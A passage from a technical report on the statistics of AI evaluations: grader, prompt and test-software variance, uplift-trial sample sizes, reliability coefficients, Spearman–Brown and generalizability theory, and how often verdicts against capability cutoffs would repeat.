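If one lenient grader marks every answer, the leniency raises the whole score, and adding items or reruns cannot correct the error. The wording of the prompt and the software that runs the test can also shift a whole score up or down. When an evaluation measures how much a model helps people, the result depends on which people took part, and giving each of them more questions does little to reduce that dependence.

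### A floor under the standard error

The variance formula for items and reruns needs a new term for each of these sources:

variance of the score = ( σ_b² + σ_w² / *R* ) / *N* + σ_p² / *P* + σ_g² / *G* + σ_s² / *S*

*P*, *G* and *S* are the numbers of prompts, graders and versions of the test software, and σ_p², σ_g² and σ_s² are the corresponding variances. The new terms contain neither *N* nor *R*, so adding items or reruns does not shrink them. The formula omits some smaller effects that average out over many items, such as a grader being strict only about certain items.

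Take the earlier example of a model with a true score of 60%, a between-item variance of 0.18 and a within-item variance of 0.06. Suppose that equally acceptable graders typically differ from their common average by four points, so that σ_g² is 0.0016, and that prompts and software add nothing. With one trial per item, the results are:

| Items | Graders | Standard error | Standard error if the evaluator ignores graders | How often the resulting 95% interval contains the true score |
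|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 6.3 points | 4.9 points | 87% |
| 1,000 | 1 | 4.3 points | 1.5 points | 52% |
| 10,000 | 1 | 4.0 points | 0.5 points | 19% |
| 100 | 3 | 5.4 points | 4.9 points | 92% |
| 1,000 | 3 | 2.8 points | 1.5 points | 73% |

With one grader, the standard error cannot fall below four points. If an evaluator calculates it from the items alone, the figure keeps shrinking as the test grows, and the intervals become less trustworthy.

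Grading errors can make a planned evaluation impractical. The earlier plan for ruling out a true score of 60% needed 149 items, each attempted once. With one grader from this group, it needs about 14,000 items. With two graders it needs 294, and with three, 222.

An evaluator who picked one grader from several that would have done equally well should include the grader term, because another choice might have changed the verdict. The evaluator can drop the term if the claim is only about the score this particular grader would give, but the grader's leniency then becomes a bias.

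### Language-model graders

Evaluators often use a language model to grade open-ended answers. Zhu, Tieleman and colleagues (2026), in *CyclicJudge*, had five models answer the 80 questions in MT-Bench, a test of general conversation, and then had the same five grade all the answers from 1 to 10. The weakest of them, Qwen 2.5 7B, received these average scores:

| Grader | Score for Qwen 2.5 7B | 95% interval |
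|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 8.39 | ± 0.16 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B (itself) | 8.02 | ± 0.15 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 7.16 | ± 0.27 |
| GPT-5.2 | 6.09 | ± 0.20 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 5.99 | ± 0.23 |

If the cutoff were 7, the model would score above it with three graders and below it with two. The intervals are narrow because they reflect only the variation among answers. The variance components that Zhu and colleagues report for this model imply a standard error, with one grader and one answer per question, of about 0.2 points if we leave out the differences between graders and about 1.0 if we include them.

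Graders can rank models in the same order but give them very different scores. On MindEval, a test of mental health support with a detailed scoring guide, four of the five graders ranked the models identically, yet their averages for Qwen ranged from 1.69 to 3.38 on a five-point scale. Such differences would matter little for a leaderboard, but they could change whether a model falls above or below a fixed cutoff.

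Zhu and colleagues suggest rotating the graders, so that each of five marks a fifth of the answers. This takes no more grading than using one grader throughout, and the average differences between the five cancel out. On MT-Bench, with five answers per question, rotation reduced the variance by 27% to 40% compared with choosing a grader at random for each answer. Rotation cannot correct for leniency that all five graders share.

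Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, measured several sources of error together. For AILuminate, a test of whether models give unsafe responses, three language models graded 141 responses from four chatbots. The choice of grader accounted for 44% of the variance in the average score. Differences in how strictly the graders scored particular responses, and in how the wording of the instructions affected them, brought the graders' total share to 73%. The wording by itself accounted for less than 0.5%.

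Messing calculated that three graders and three versions of the instructions would cut the standard error by 49%, at nine times the cost of the usual design with one of each. Using five versions and repeating every judgment eight times would cost 120 times as much as the usual design and cut the error by only another 5%.

Messing also confirmed that intervals can become less accurate as a test grows. The data were 4,676 comparisons from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two responses. In simulations with one grader and one prompt, 95% intervals contained the correct value about 95% of the time with 100 comparisons, but only 78% of the time with 2,000.

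These figures come from tests that call for judgment. Grader error arises when someone has to score written protocols or research plans against a rubric. A multiple-choice virology question has an answer key, and a hacking task may end when the model retrieves a secret file, so neither needs an error term for graders.

### A limit on what extra items can buy

When two models share a grader, general leniency cancels out of the comparison. But a grader may also favor one model's style, and more items do not remove that. Anand (2026), in *Ask Which, Not How Good*, calculated how much it limits a benchmark's reliability coefficient, the share of variation in observed scores that reflects real differences between the models. With one grader and unlimited items, the coefficient can rise no higher than

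ceiling = σ_m² / ( σ_m² + σ_mg² )

Here σ_m² is the variance between the models' true scores, and σ_mg² is the variance in how much particular graders favor particular models.

Anand estimated these ceilings from 350,000 judgments. Nine language models graded 14 models, each with three different prompts, on a scale from 0 to 5. Three of the graders, including an outdated model and a deliberately weak one, were there to test the method, so Anand prefers the results for the other six.

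| Questions | Ceiling, six current graders | Ceiling, all nine graders |
|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| AlpacaEval 2 | 0.83 | 0.71 |
| Arena-Hard | 0.92 | 0.79 |
| Anand's own set | 0.93 | 0.75 |

A common target is 0.8. On MT-Bench, a single grader cannot reach it with any number of items, because the ceiling is 0.798 before rounding, even when only the six current graders are considered. When all nine graders are included, a single grader falls short on every set. Even with unlimited items, two models would then have to differ by 0.4 to 1.1 points, depending on the set, for the difference to be clear.

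The grading format matters as much as the choice of graders. Replacing Anand's general instructions with MT-Bench's, which use a wider scale and supply reference answers for some questions, raised the ceiling on matched data from 0.62 to 0.80. Asking which of two responses was better, instead of asking for a score, raised it to 0.99. That estimate comes from only 11 combinations of model and prompt, but even the low end of its interval, 0.93, is higher than scoring reached with the same general instructions and all nine graders. In comparisons, however, a model won 8.6 percentage points more often when its response came first, so an evaluator has to run each comparison in both orders.

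Grader error affects a verdict against a fixed cutoff more than these ceilings suggest. Anand points out that the formula covers only relative error, meaning error in comparisons between models. General leniency cancels out in those comparisons, but it counts in full when a score is compared with a fixed cutoff. If the cutoff comes from human performance, the evaluator can cancel some of the leniency by having the same grader mark the human answers. The evaluator could also have the grader compare each of the model's answers with an expert's, and set the cutoff as a share of comparisons won. Neither approach would help if the grader prefers the way models write.

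### Asking the same grader again

A grader may also give different verdicts on the same responses. In Yagubyan (2026), *The Coin Flip Judge?*, two OpenAI models chose the better of two responses on 29 tasks, 50 times per task. On average, 13.6% of a grader's choices went against its own majority for the task (the "flip rate"). On a task with a flip rate of 14%, two new judgments differ about 24% of the time (2 × 0.14 × 0.86).

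Flip rates varied widely between tasks. The median was 4% for one grader and 6% for the other, but each grader's rate exceeded 20% on eight of the 29 tasks. Yagubyan chose responses of similar quality, which makes flips more likely. Yagubyan also varied which response came first, so some flips may reflect a preference for one position.

This kind of inconsistency is the least serious for an evaluation with many items, because it averages out if the flips on different items are independent. A flip rate of 13.6% then contributes at most 3.4 percentage points to the standard error with 100 items, and at most 1.1 with 1,000. The inconsistency matters more for a long task that gets a single grade.

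Repeating each grader's judgments does not resolve disagreement between graders. The two models reached different majorities on seven of the 29 tasks, and rewording the instructions changed the majority in five of the 20 cases tested. Yagubyan calculates that a vote among 11 judgments matches the grader's 50-judgment majority 95% of the time, but a different grader, or the same one with different instructions, might reach a different majority. Setting the temperature to zero reduced the flip rates to 2.8% and 7.9%, but this greater consistency does not make a grader more accurate.

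### Prompts and test software

The wording of a question seems to matter little as long as the model understands what form of answer to give. Messing tested three models on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions on academic subjects. Accuracy ranged from 83.9% to 85.3% across four prompts, and wording accounted for only 2.7% of the variance in the average score. Messing excluded a fifth prompt that did not tell the models to answer with a letter. Many responses to it ran too long and were incomplete, and marking them wrong would have raised the prompts' share of the variance to 70%. An evaluator who sees an unexpectedly low score should therefore read some responses before concluding that the model lacks the capability.

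An attacker can try many prompts and keep the one that works best, so for dangerous capabilities, a model's score with a good prompt may be more relevant than its average across prompts. But choosing the prompt that scores highest on the test items also selects for luck, so it is safer to choose the prompt on one set of items and measure the score on another.

In agentic tests, software often called a harness supplies the model's instructions and tools and controls how it proceeds from step to step. Messing reanalyzed 22,198 trials from Terminal-Bench, in which 17 models attempted 89 command-line tasks using six harnesses. The effect of combining a particular model with a particular harness had a standard deviation of 3.5 points, more than twice the 1.34-point margin Anthropic published for Claude Opus 4.5 on Terminal-Bench. The leaderboard's intervals separated four of the 16 pairs of neighboring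 models, but none once Messing included variation between harnesses.

Results on the VCT, the virology question set that Anthropic runs on its models, show that a change in test software can affect both a ranking and a verdict. Before testing Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic updated the software to support newer models' settings for thinking and effort.

| Model | Old software | New software |
|---|---|---|
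| Claude Opus 5 | 0.59 | 0.55 |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 0.56 | 0.59 |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | Not given | 0.58 |

Opus 5 led Mythos 5 by three points on the old version and trailed it by four on the new one. Anthropic does not say how many trials it ran, so readers cannot tell how much of the change came from the software rather than chance. The verdicts stayed the same because even the lowest of these scores is 33 points above the cutoff of 0.221. Anthropic reasonably did not consider the differences meaningful for its judgment about known biological weapons.

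Comparisons between models are much less reliable. Mythos 5.1 scored one point lower than Opus 5 did on the old software, but three points higher than Opus 5 did on the new software. An evaluator who changes the software should rerun at least one earlier model on both versions, as Anthropic did.

Software can also hide variation in graders' judgments. Anand tried to collect repeated judgments through a service that stored its responses, and 99.8% of the repeats initially came back as exact copies of the first, which would have made the graders appear perfectly consistent. Some graders also returned empty responses because Anand had allowed them too little text to finish reasoning. Checking for duplicate and empty responses would catch both problems.

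### Participants in uplift trials

An uplift trial measures how much a model helps people by comparing a group that can use it with a control group that can't. Anthropic has run trials in which people had up to two days to plan how to acquire a biological weapon. Some participants had only basic internet resources, and others also had Claude. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025), the groups in Anthropic's 2025 trial had 8 to 10 people each.

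The sampling unit in such a trial is the person, so the variance of a group's average follows the formula for items and reruns, with people in place of items and questions in place of reruns. Suppose people's abilities have a standard deviation of 15 points and each answer adds random variation with a standard deviation of 40 points. If ten people answer ten questions each, the standard error of their average is 6.2 points. Giving the same ten people unlimited questions would lower it to 4.7, while adding ten more people who answer ten questions each would lower it to 4.4.

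In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) tested people on computer-based biology problems in two ways. Ten people without science backgrounds answered many questions over two months, alternating between working with and without language models. Another 47 people, who had technical backgrounds, typically did one long task each, either with or without models. Alternating reduces the effect of differences in ability because each person is compared with themselves, but ten people provide little evidence about how much the benefit varies from person to person. Overall, participants with models were 4.16 times as accurate as those without (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87).

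Small groups make a ratio particularly uncertain. In Anthropic's trial of virus protocols, the group using Claude Opus 4.5 averaged 1.97 times the control group's score, just below the cutoff of 2. Suppose there were ten people in each group, and that scores had a standard deviation equal to half the average in the control group and a third of the average in the Opus group. The usual method works with the logarithm of the ratio:

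standard error of the log ratio = √( ( 0.50² + 0.33² ) / 10 ) = 0.19

With groups this small, a 95% interval extends about 2.1 standard errors each way, or 0.40 on the log scale. Converting back to a ratio means dividing and multiplying 1.97 by *e*^0.40, or 1.49, which gives an interval from 1.3 to 2.9. The model might therefore have raised people's average score by about 30% or nearly tripled it. More than two-thirds of the variance in this estimate comes from the control group, whose scores vary more relative to their average.

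With the same spread, a study needs about 27 people per group to have an 80% chance of ruling out a ratio of 2 when the true ratio is 1.5. This allows a 5% chance of missing the capability if the true ratio is 2. If the true ratio were 1.97, the study would need about 9,800 people per group.

In *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026) argue that uplift trials should have at least 95% power to detect the smallest effect that would be a safety concern, and that existing trials by Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta are too small. The strength of this criticism depends on the size of that effect. Their example is a fivefold improvement, which ten people per group could easily detect with the spread assumed above. But ten per group is far too few when the cutoff is a ratio of 2 and the result is close to it.

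Even a large trial can be uninformative if hardly anyone succeeds. The laboratory trial in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* had 153 participants, but only nine completed the core sequence of tasks: 4 of 77 with language models and 5 of 76 without. The success rate with models was 0.79 times the rate without them, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19% and 40%, at which about 75 people per group would give 90% power. At the observed rates, the power to detect a doubling of the odds of success was about 36%.

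After the trial, the researchers pooled results from all five tasks and estimated a ratio of 1.42 for a typical task, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62. Both intervals include 2, so the trial does not rule out a doubling, but it is reasonable evidence against a very large benefit from mid-2025 models.

Some evaluations score whole teams. In one exercise with Mythos 5.1, five teams, each with a biologist and an expert in using language models, planned how to protect crops from an engineered disease. Two of the biologists were specialists in plant disease and three were not. The specialist teams scored slightly higher on average, but the graders could not reliably tell the two kinds of team apart, and the best generalist team beat a specialist team on every measure. Anthropic concluded that the generalists had largely overcome their lack of expertise. But the exercise was too small to show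 a difference by the usual 5% standard. There are ten ways to choose two teams out of five, so even if the specialist teams had taken the top two places, that would happen by chance one time in ten. The lack of a clear difference is therefore weak evidence that the model made up for the generalists' lack of expertise.

### Disagreement among experts

The three chemistry experts who disagreed about Mythos 5.1 rated its help on a scale from 0 to 4. The two who compared it to a knowledgeable expert in effect gave it a 3, and the third gave it a 0.

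If three experts give ratings of 3, 3 and 0, the average is 2 and its standard error is 1. With only three ratings, a 95% interval extends 4.3 standard errors each way, making it far wider than the whole scale. The median is 3, so using it instead of the average raises the result by a full level. The third expert may be a harsher judge, may have chosen a scenario that suited the model badly, or may have been less skilled at getting help from it. One rating from each person is not enough to tell which explanation is right.

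Anthropic also reports that no expert has yet given a model the top rating, equal to a world-leading expert. The three chemists' ratings alone are weak evidence, because by the zero-success formula they are consistent with up to 63% of similar experts giving that rating.

Experts who train together can still disagree. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026), three psychiatrists rated 360 chatbot responses to people with mental health problems. They used a shared rubric with eight criteria and first spent 90 minutes practicing and discussing their ratings. Depending on the criterion, 9% to 30% of the variance in a single psychiatrist's ratings reflected differences between the responses. Averaging the three psychiatrists' ratings raised this to between 22% and 56%. The psychiatrists disagreed most about some of the most dangerous subjects,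 including suicide.

Much of the disagreement was consistent. One psychiatrist gave responses an average of 3.82 out of 5 for making the limits of AI clear, while another gave them 2.13. With a cutoff of 3, the two would have reached opposite verdicts, and rating more responses would only have made each verdict more certain. Interviews showed that they differed because the stricter psychiatrist gave high marks only if the chatbot explicitly said it was an AI and not a professional, while the more lenient one accepted a suggestion to seek professional help.

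Experts may agree more about whether a chemistry protocol would work than about how a chatbot should behave, because the answer depends less on values. But nobody can safely carry out a dangerous protocol to check, so evaluators still depend on expert opinion.

Replacing the experts with language models would not solve the problem. In Anand's analysis of an older set of automatically written summaries, language-model graders disagreed with one another less than human experts did about which systems were better. However, using nine graders and fifty items instead of one grader and ten items raised the reliability coefficient from 0.71 to 0.96 but raised the correlation with the experts' consensus only from 0.60 to 0.71.

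An evaluator with few experts can learn more by having the same people also rate an earlier model. An expert who rates both models harshly can still show which one helps more. Some of the biology experts who tested Mythos 5.1 had also tested Mythos 5, and they rated the new model equal to or below the old one. Their ratings are better evidence of the change between the two models than ratings from different panels would be. They do not show whether either model is above a fixed cutoff, because the scores still depend on how strict the experts are.

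## Reliability coefficients and the Spearman–Brown formula

AI evaluators have borrowed two tools that psychologists designed for comparing people who take the same test. The reliability coefficient summarizes how repeatable a set of scores is, usually as a number between 0 and 1. The Spearman–Brown formula predicts how that number changes when a test gets longer. Both tools also work for comparing models, but they are easy to misread when a developer wants to know whether one model is above a cutoff.

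### What the coefficients count as error

Classical test theory starts from one equation:

observed score = true score + error

The error averages zero over endless repetitions and is unrelated to the true score. If several models take the same evaluation, the variance of their observed scores is therefore the variance of their true scores, σ_T², plus the error variance, σ_E². The reliability coefficient is the share that comes from true scores:

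*r* = σ_T² / ( σ_T² + σ_E² )

Nobody can observe true scores, so evaluators estimate *r* from how the observed scores vary. The usual methods differ in what they count as error. In this invented example, five models each attempt five items once, and the evaluator then repeats the run. More attempts time out on the second run, and every model solves one fewer item.

| Model | Item 1 | Item 2 | Item 3 | Item 4 | Item 5 | First run | Second run |
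|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 5 | 4 |
| B | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 4 | 3 |
| C | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 3 | 2 |
| D | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| E | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Cronbach's alpha needs only one run. For *N* items, the formula is

α = *N* / ( *N* − 1 ) × ( 1 − sum of the item variances / variance of the totals )

On the first run, the item variances add up to 1.04 and the totals have a variance of 2, so alpha is 1.25 × 0.48 = 0.60. Alpha is high when models that solve one item tend to solve the others too. It counts inconsistency between items as error, such as model E solving item 2 when the stronger model D did not. It can't detect the timeouts, because it uses a single run. Stanford AIMS Lab notes that alpha understates reliability when some items separate strong models from weak ones much better than others do.

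The test–retest correlation compares the models' totals on the two runs. Here it is 1.00, because the gaps between the models' totals were the same on both runs. This coefficient treats only changes in the models' relative standing as error. It doesn't capture error from the choice of items, since both runs use the same ones, or from a shift that affects every model equally.

The one-way intraclass correlation does count such a shift. It compares the variation between models with the disagreement between runs of the same model. With *K* runs it is

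( MSB − MSW ) / ( MSB + ( *K* − 1 ) × MSW )

MSB and MSW are the mean squares between and within models, which are 5 and 0.5 here. The result is 4.5 / 5.5 = 0.82. (The intraclass correlation ρ used earlier for reruns is a similar calculation, with one model's items in place of the models.)

The same evaluation therefore has a reliability of 0.60, 1.00 or 0.82, depending on the coefficient. If the cutoff is 50%, model C scores above it on the first run and below it on the second, even though the test–retest correlation is perfect.

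### Deriving and using the formula

Charles Spearman and William Brown each published the formula in 1910. Suppose an evaluation consists of *k* parts that measure the same thing with the same error variance, and the errors in different parts are unrelated. Averaging the parts leaves the variance of the true scores unchanged and divides the error variance by *k*:

*r*ₖ = σ_T² / ( σ_T² + σ_E² / *k* )

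Multiply the top and bottom by *k*, then divide both by σ_T² + σ_E². Since σ_T² is a share *r* of that sum and σ_E² is the remaining 1 − *r*, the result is

*r*ₖ = *k* × *r* / ( 1 + ( *k* − 1 ) × *r* )

Solving for *k* gives the length needed to reach a target reliability *R*:

*k* = *R* × ( 1 − *r* ) / ( *r* × ( 1 − *R* ) )

Doubling the length of a test with a reliability of 0.70 raises its reliability to 1.4 / 1.7 = 0.82. Reaching 0.90 requires a test about 3.9 times as long as the original (0.27 / 0.07). The ratio of true-score variance to error variance grows in proportion to test length. At a reliability of 0.70 the ratio is 7 to 3, and doubling the test makes it 14 to 3. A reliability of 0.90 requires a ratio of 9 to 1, and 0.95 requires 19 to 1, so going from 0.90 to 0.95 means slightly more than doubling the test again.

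The formula also lets evaluators estimate reliability from two halves of one dataset. They correlate the halves and apply the formula with *k* = 2, because the full dataset is twice the size of each half. *Right Order, Wrong Scale* (2026) did this with human ratings related to different occupations, splitting the raters at random 200 times. The median correlation between halves was 0.049 for occupations, which the formula converts to 0.093. The estimate was 0.065 for individual tasks but 0.731 for families of occupations, probably because each family's average pools many more ratings. A reliability coefficient is therefore hard to interpret unless evaluators report what they were comparing.

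*PainterBench* (2026), a test of creativity in drawing for AI models, used the inverse formula to decide how many ratings each drawing needed. In an earlier collection of drawings, a single creativity rating had a reliability of 0.39. At that level, five ratings are enough to reach the benchmark's target of 0.75, and eight give 0.84. *PainterBench* then estimated the single-rating reliability of its own questions in a pilot with 30 drawings. With the chosen number of ratings, the predicted reliability for creativity was 0.85, or 0.76 from the lower bound of the pilot estimate. Planning from the lower bound is sensible because the inverse formula divides by *r*, which magnifies any error in a small estimate.

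That error can be very large when few models are tested. Gringras (2026), in *Safety Under Scaffolding*, tested six models on four safety benchmarks and estimated a reliability of 0.251 for the combined score, with a 95% interval from 0.000 to 0.879. If the true reliability were 0.251, reaching 0.80 would require about 48 similar benchmarks, 12 times as many. The four benchmarks would already exceed 0.80 if the true value were at the top of the interval, but no number of benchmarks would reach it if the true value were zero. Gringras reasonably concludes that deployment decisions should not rest on a single combined score.

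*The Metacognitive Probe* (2026) reports an alpha of 0.56 across five task scores for eight models. The usual 95% interval, which assumes the models are independent, would run from about −0.2 to 0.9, but the paper identifies only about five independent training lineages among them.

A true reliability can't be negative, but an estimate can. Li and Ni (2026), in *Measured or Real?*, found estimates as low as −0.06 for measures of how hard images were for a model to learn. They then used the estimates in another of Spearman's formulas, which corrects for measurement error by dividing the correlation between two measures by the square root of the product of their reliabilities. In 70 of 100 image categories, the "corrected" correlation was larger than 1 in magnitude, which is impossible for a real correlation.

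### What "length" means

An evaluator can lengthen a test by adding items, reruns or graders, and each reduces a different part of the error. Suppose an evaluation has 50 items, one trial per item and one grader. The models' true scores have a variance of 70 squared percentage points, so a typical model is about eight points from the average. The error variance is 30, for three reasons:

- Some models are unusually good or bad at particular items, which contributes 15.
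- Luck in the trials contributes 6.
- The grader favors some models over others, which contributes 9.

The reliability is 70 / 100 = 0.70, and the formula predicts 0.82 for a test twice as long.

| What the evaluator doubles | Error variance | Reliability | Reliability if the increase were endless |
|---|---|---|---|
| Items | 19.5 | 0.78 | 0.89 |
| Trials per item | 27 | 0.72 | 0.74 |
| Graders | 25.5 | 0.73 | 0.77 |
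| Items and graders | 15 | 0.82 | 1.00 |

The prediction is right only if the evaluator doubles both items and graders. Doubling the items also doubles the trials, which halves the contribution from luck. Under the formula, a test 3.9 times as long would have a reliability of 0.90, but the evaluator could not reach that by adding only items, only trials or only graders, however many.

Predictions are even less accurate if the starting coefficient comes from reruns. When the items and grader stay the same, only luck in the trials counts as error, so the test–retest correlation in this example would be 0.94. The formula then predicts 0.97 with two trials per item. That is correct for comparing the models on these 50 items with this grader. But if the evaluator cares about the wider domain and would accept other graders, the second trial raises the reliability only from 0.70 to 0.72.

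The formula can be very accurate when the added measurements are interchangeable. *k-Rater Reliability* (Wong and Paritosh, 2022) examines a dataset in which 13 people rated the similarity of 353 pairs of words. One person's ratings had a reliability of 0.59 and the average of all 13 had a reliability of 0.95, as the formula predicts. The paper also reports two new sets of 13 ratings per pair, collected from paid online workers who were all drawn from the same large group. Starting from just two ratings per pair, the formula closely predicted the measured reliability of averages of up to 13.

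Repeated judgments by one language-model grader can vary much less than judgments by different graders. Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior*, had language models grade emotional-support conversations. They measured noise of 0.095 when one grader repeated its judgments and 1.439 between different graders, about 15 times as much. The two kinds of noise were almost uncorrelated, so graders could still disagree about a conversation that one grader scored consistently. Projecting the reliability of one grader's repeated judgments to a panel of five would badly overestimate the panel's reliability.

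### When the formula holds

The classical derivation requires parallel parts, meaning that each model has the same true score on every part and all parts have the same error variance. The formula still holds if one part is harder than another, as long as the harder part lowers every model's score by the same amount. Real items rarely meet these requirements, since a model may know a lot about one pathogen and little about the next.

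Later results assume random sampling from a large pool instead of parallel parts. In 1976 Zimmerman proved a version of the formula that doesn't require the parts to be identical. Ellis (2023), in *The Spearman-Brown Formula and Reliabilities of Random Test Forms*, explains how the formula applies to randomly drawn items. Before the draw, every position in the test has the same chance of receiving any given item, whatever its difficulty or the skill it tests, so the positions are interchangeable even though the items differ. The formula then holds exactly for the correlation between two randomly drawn tests of the same length, calculated over all the tests the evaluator might have drawn.

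An evaluator, however, has one particular test. Ellis proves that the formula also holds approximately for that test if it is long enough. As the evaluator adds randomly drawn items, Ellis uses the inverse formula to convert the test's reliability back to the scale of a single item. With probability 1, the converted value approaches

σ_∞² / ( σ_∞² + average error variance of an item )

Here σ_∞² is the variance of the models' true scores over the whole pool. The proof uses the law of large numbers. As the test grows, each model's average true score on the chosen items approaches its average over the pool, and the items' average error variance approaches the pool's average. The items can test any number of skills, but their errors must be independent given the models' abilities, and the pool must be so large that the same item almost never comes up twice.

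Predictions from a short test are less dependable, because its items may be better or worse than most. Ellis imagines a pool with three kinds of item, whose error variances are 3, 6 and 9, when the true-score variance is 1. The best kind has a reliability of 0.25. Applying the Spearman–Brown formula to one such item gives a predicted reliability of 0.50 for three items. If the two added items had an error variance of 6, the actual reliability would be 0.375. Across all possible draws, the median reliability is 0.14 for one item and 0.33 for three, which agrees with the formula.

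Ellis also ran simulations with tests of up to 50 items. When every item depended on the same skill, the formula predicted the average reliability at other lengths to within 0.02. With five unrelated skills, the largest error in each case was between 0.03 and 0.12, and predictions for longer tests tended to be too high. One reason is that a short test's mix of skills counts as part of the true score, so models that happen to suit the mix appear reliably better than they would over the whole pool. Even with a single skill, the reliability of ten-item tests from the same pool had a median standard deviation of 0.034, so an evaluator may start from an unrepresentative figure. The simulations don't show whether evaluations of frontier models come close to random sampling.

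### Generalizability theory

Lee Cronbach and colleagues set out generalizability theory in 1972 to handle several sources of error at once. The evaluator first runs a study in which the models, items and graders all vary, and estimates a variance component for each source and each combination of sources. The components then show how reliable other designs would be. For *N* items and *G* graders, the coefficient for ranking models is

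Eρ² = σ_m² / ( σ_m² + σ_mi² / *N* + σ_mg² / *G* + σ_mig² / ( *N* × *G* ) )

As in the ceiling formula for a single grader, σ_m² is the variance in the models' true scores, and σ_mg² is the variance from graders' preferences for particular models. σ_mi² is the variance from models' particular strengths and weaknesses on items, and it also includes luck if there is one trial per item. σ_mig² is the remaining variance. If items are the only source of error, the formula reduces to the Spearman–Brown formula.

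The coefficient for absolute scores, Φ, has three more error terms in the denominator:

σ_i² / *N* + σ_g² / *G* + σ_ig² / ( *N* × *G* )

These cover how difficult the items are overall, how lenient the graders are overall, and how strict each grader is about particular items. Hard items or a strict grader can move a model below a fixed cutoff without changing the ranking, so Φ is the more relevant coefficient for judging a model against the cutoff.

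In the 50-item example, suppose general difficulty adds an error variance of 14, leniency adds 16, and the remaining terms are negligible. The standard error in the last column includes every source of error.

| Items | Graders | Ranking coefficient (Eρ²) | Absolute coefficient (Φ) | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1 | 0.70 | 0.54 | 7.7 points |
| 200 | 1 | 0.83 | 0.67 | 5.8 points |
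| 50 | 3 | 0.74 | 0.62 | 6.6 points |
| 200 | 3 | 0.89 | 0.80 | 4.1 points |

With 200 items and one grader, the evaluation ranks models fairly well, but a typical score is almost six points from the model's true score.

The number of variance components grows quickly as evaluators add sources of variation. *Evaluating Nonuniform Dependability Across Response Conditions* (2026), which reports both coefficients for automated essay scoring, crossed 300 people with two tasks, six ways of encoding the text and four scoring methods. That design has 15 components. Messing recommends a small pilot that varies only what will vary in real use. Such a pilot is easier to run with language models than with people, because extra prompts, reruns and graders mostly require only more computing.

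### The spread of the models tested

The main problem with using any of these coefficients to judge a verdict is that they all depend on which other models took the test. Suppose the error variance is 1, so the standard error is one point. If the models' true scores have a variance of 9, the reliability is 9 / 10 = 0.90. If they have a variance of 1, the reliability is 1 / 2 = 0.50. Each score is equally precise in both groups. In either group, a model whose true score is two points, or two standard errors, above the cutoff would score below it about one time in forty. A developer could raise the coefficient by adding a few old, weak models to the comparison, without learning anything more about the new model.

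*Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (Zhu, 2026) measured this effect. Claude Haiku 4.5 graded short answers to science questions against ten-item checklists, and 4.72% of its verdicts were wrong. The study compared answers rather than models, but the arithmetic is the same. KR-20, the version of alpha for right-or-wrong items, was 0.522 for Haiku's verdicts and 0.523 for the correct ones, so a perfect grader would have looked hardly any more reliable.

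Zhu then simulated sets of answers that varied more or less in quality, keeping the error rate at 4.72%. The coefficient ranged from 0.01, when all the answers were at the same level of quality, to 0.68, when they varied widely. A grader that was wrong 20% of the time had a slightly higher coefficient (0.457) than one that was wrong 10% of the time (0.451), because the answers it graded varied more.

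Real comparisons of models show the same dependence. Anand measured how much of the variation in graders' scores came from real differences between the systems tested, each a combination of a model and a prompt. On a set of questions that Anand had chosen to separate systems, the share was 16.6% with models from 2024 to 2026 but 1.9% with ten current frontier models. On MT-Bench, a set of general conversation questions, it fell from 4.5% to 2.8%. Developers mostly need to judge new frontier models, and a coefficient from a wider range of models would overstate how well the test tells frontier models apart.

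One test can also have a higher coefficient than another but less precise scores, so the coefficient can't replace the standard error. With 30 questions and one grader, the ranking coefficient was 0.70 for Anand's set and 0.46 for MT-Bench. But Anand's published error figures imply a standard error of about 0.45 points on the five-point scale for Anand's set and 0.23 for MT-Bench. The smaller standard error doesn't make MT-Bench the better test, because its scores are also closer together and a given difference in ability moves a model fewer points away from a cutoff.

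If a report gives only a reliability coefficient and the standard deviation of the models' observed scores, readers can recover the standard error:

standard error = standard deviation × √( 1 − *r* )

In Stanford AIMS Lab's example, a standard deviation of five points and a reliability of 0.90 give a standard error of 1.6 points. This is an average over the models tested, and it includes only the sources of error that the coefficient reflects. For the five models in the first table, alpha gives a standard error of 0.9 items, which doesn't account for the timeouts that moved model C below the cutoff. Using the test–retest correlation instead gives a standard error of zero.

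It is usually better to estimate the standard error directly. Anand could estimate the error to within about 7% because it drew on tens of thousands of judgments, but its estimate of the variance between systems was uncertain by more than 100% because it had only 42 systems. A developer testing one new model has even less information about that variance, and doesn't need it to compare a score with a cutoff. Suppose the test in the example with an error variance of 1 were made four times as long by adding parallel parts. The reliability would rise from 0.90 to 0.97 in the varied group and from 0.50 to 0.80 in the similar one, but the standard error would fall from one point to half a point in both.

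## How often a second evaluation would give the same verdict

A standard error gives the typical size of the error in a score, but a reader may want to know whether the verdict would change if the developer ran the evaluation again. Schools and licensing bodies face the same question when they set pass marks, and educational testing has two relevant measures. Decision consistency is the probability that two independent runs give the same verdict. Decision accuracy is the probability that a run gives the same verdict as the true score would.

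How often a second run would give the same verdict depends on what counts as a second run. NCME's *Educational Measurement* (2026), a handbook for testing specialists, treats a test form as one specified set of measurement conditions, and alternate forms as different but similar sets. In an AI evaluation, a second run might reuse the items and the grader or replace both. Verdicts will usually differ more often if the items and grader are both replaced.

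### The probability for one model

Suppose a model has a true score *τ*, the evaluation has a standard error *σ*, and the cutoff is *c*. If scores follow a bell curve around the true score, the probability that a run lands above the cutoff is

*q* = *F*( ( *τ* − *c* ) / *σ* )

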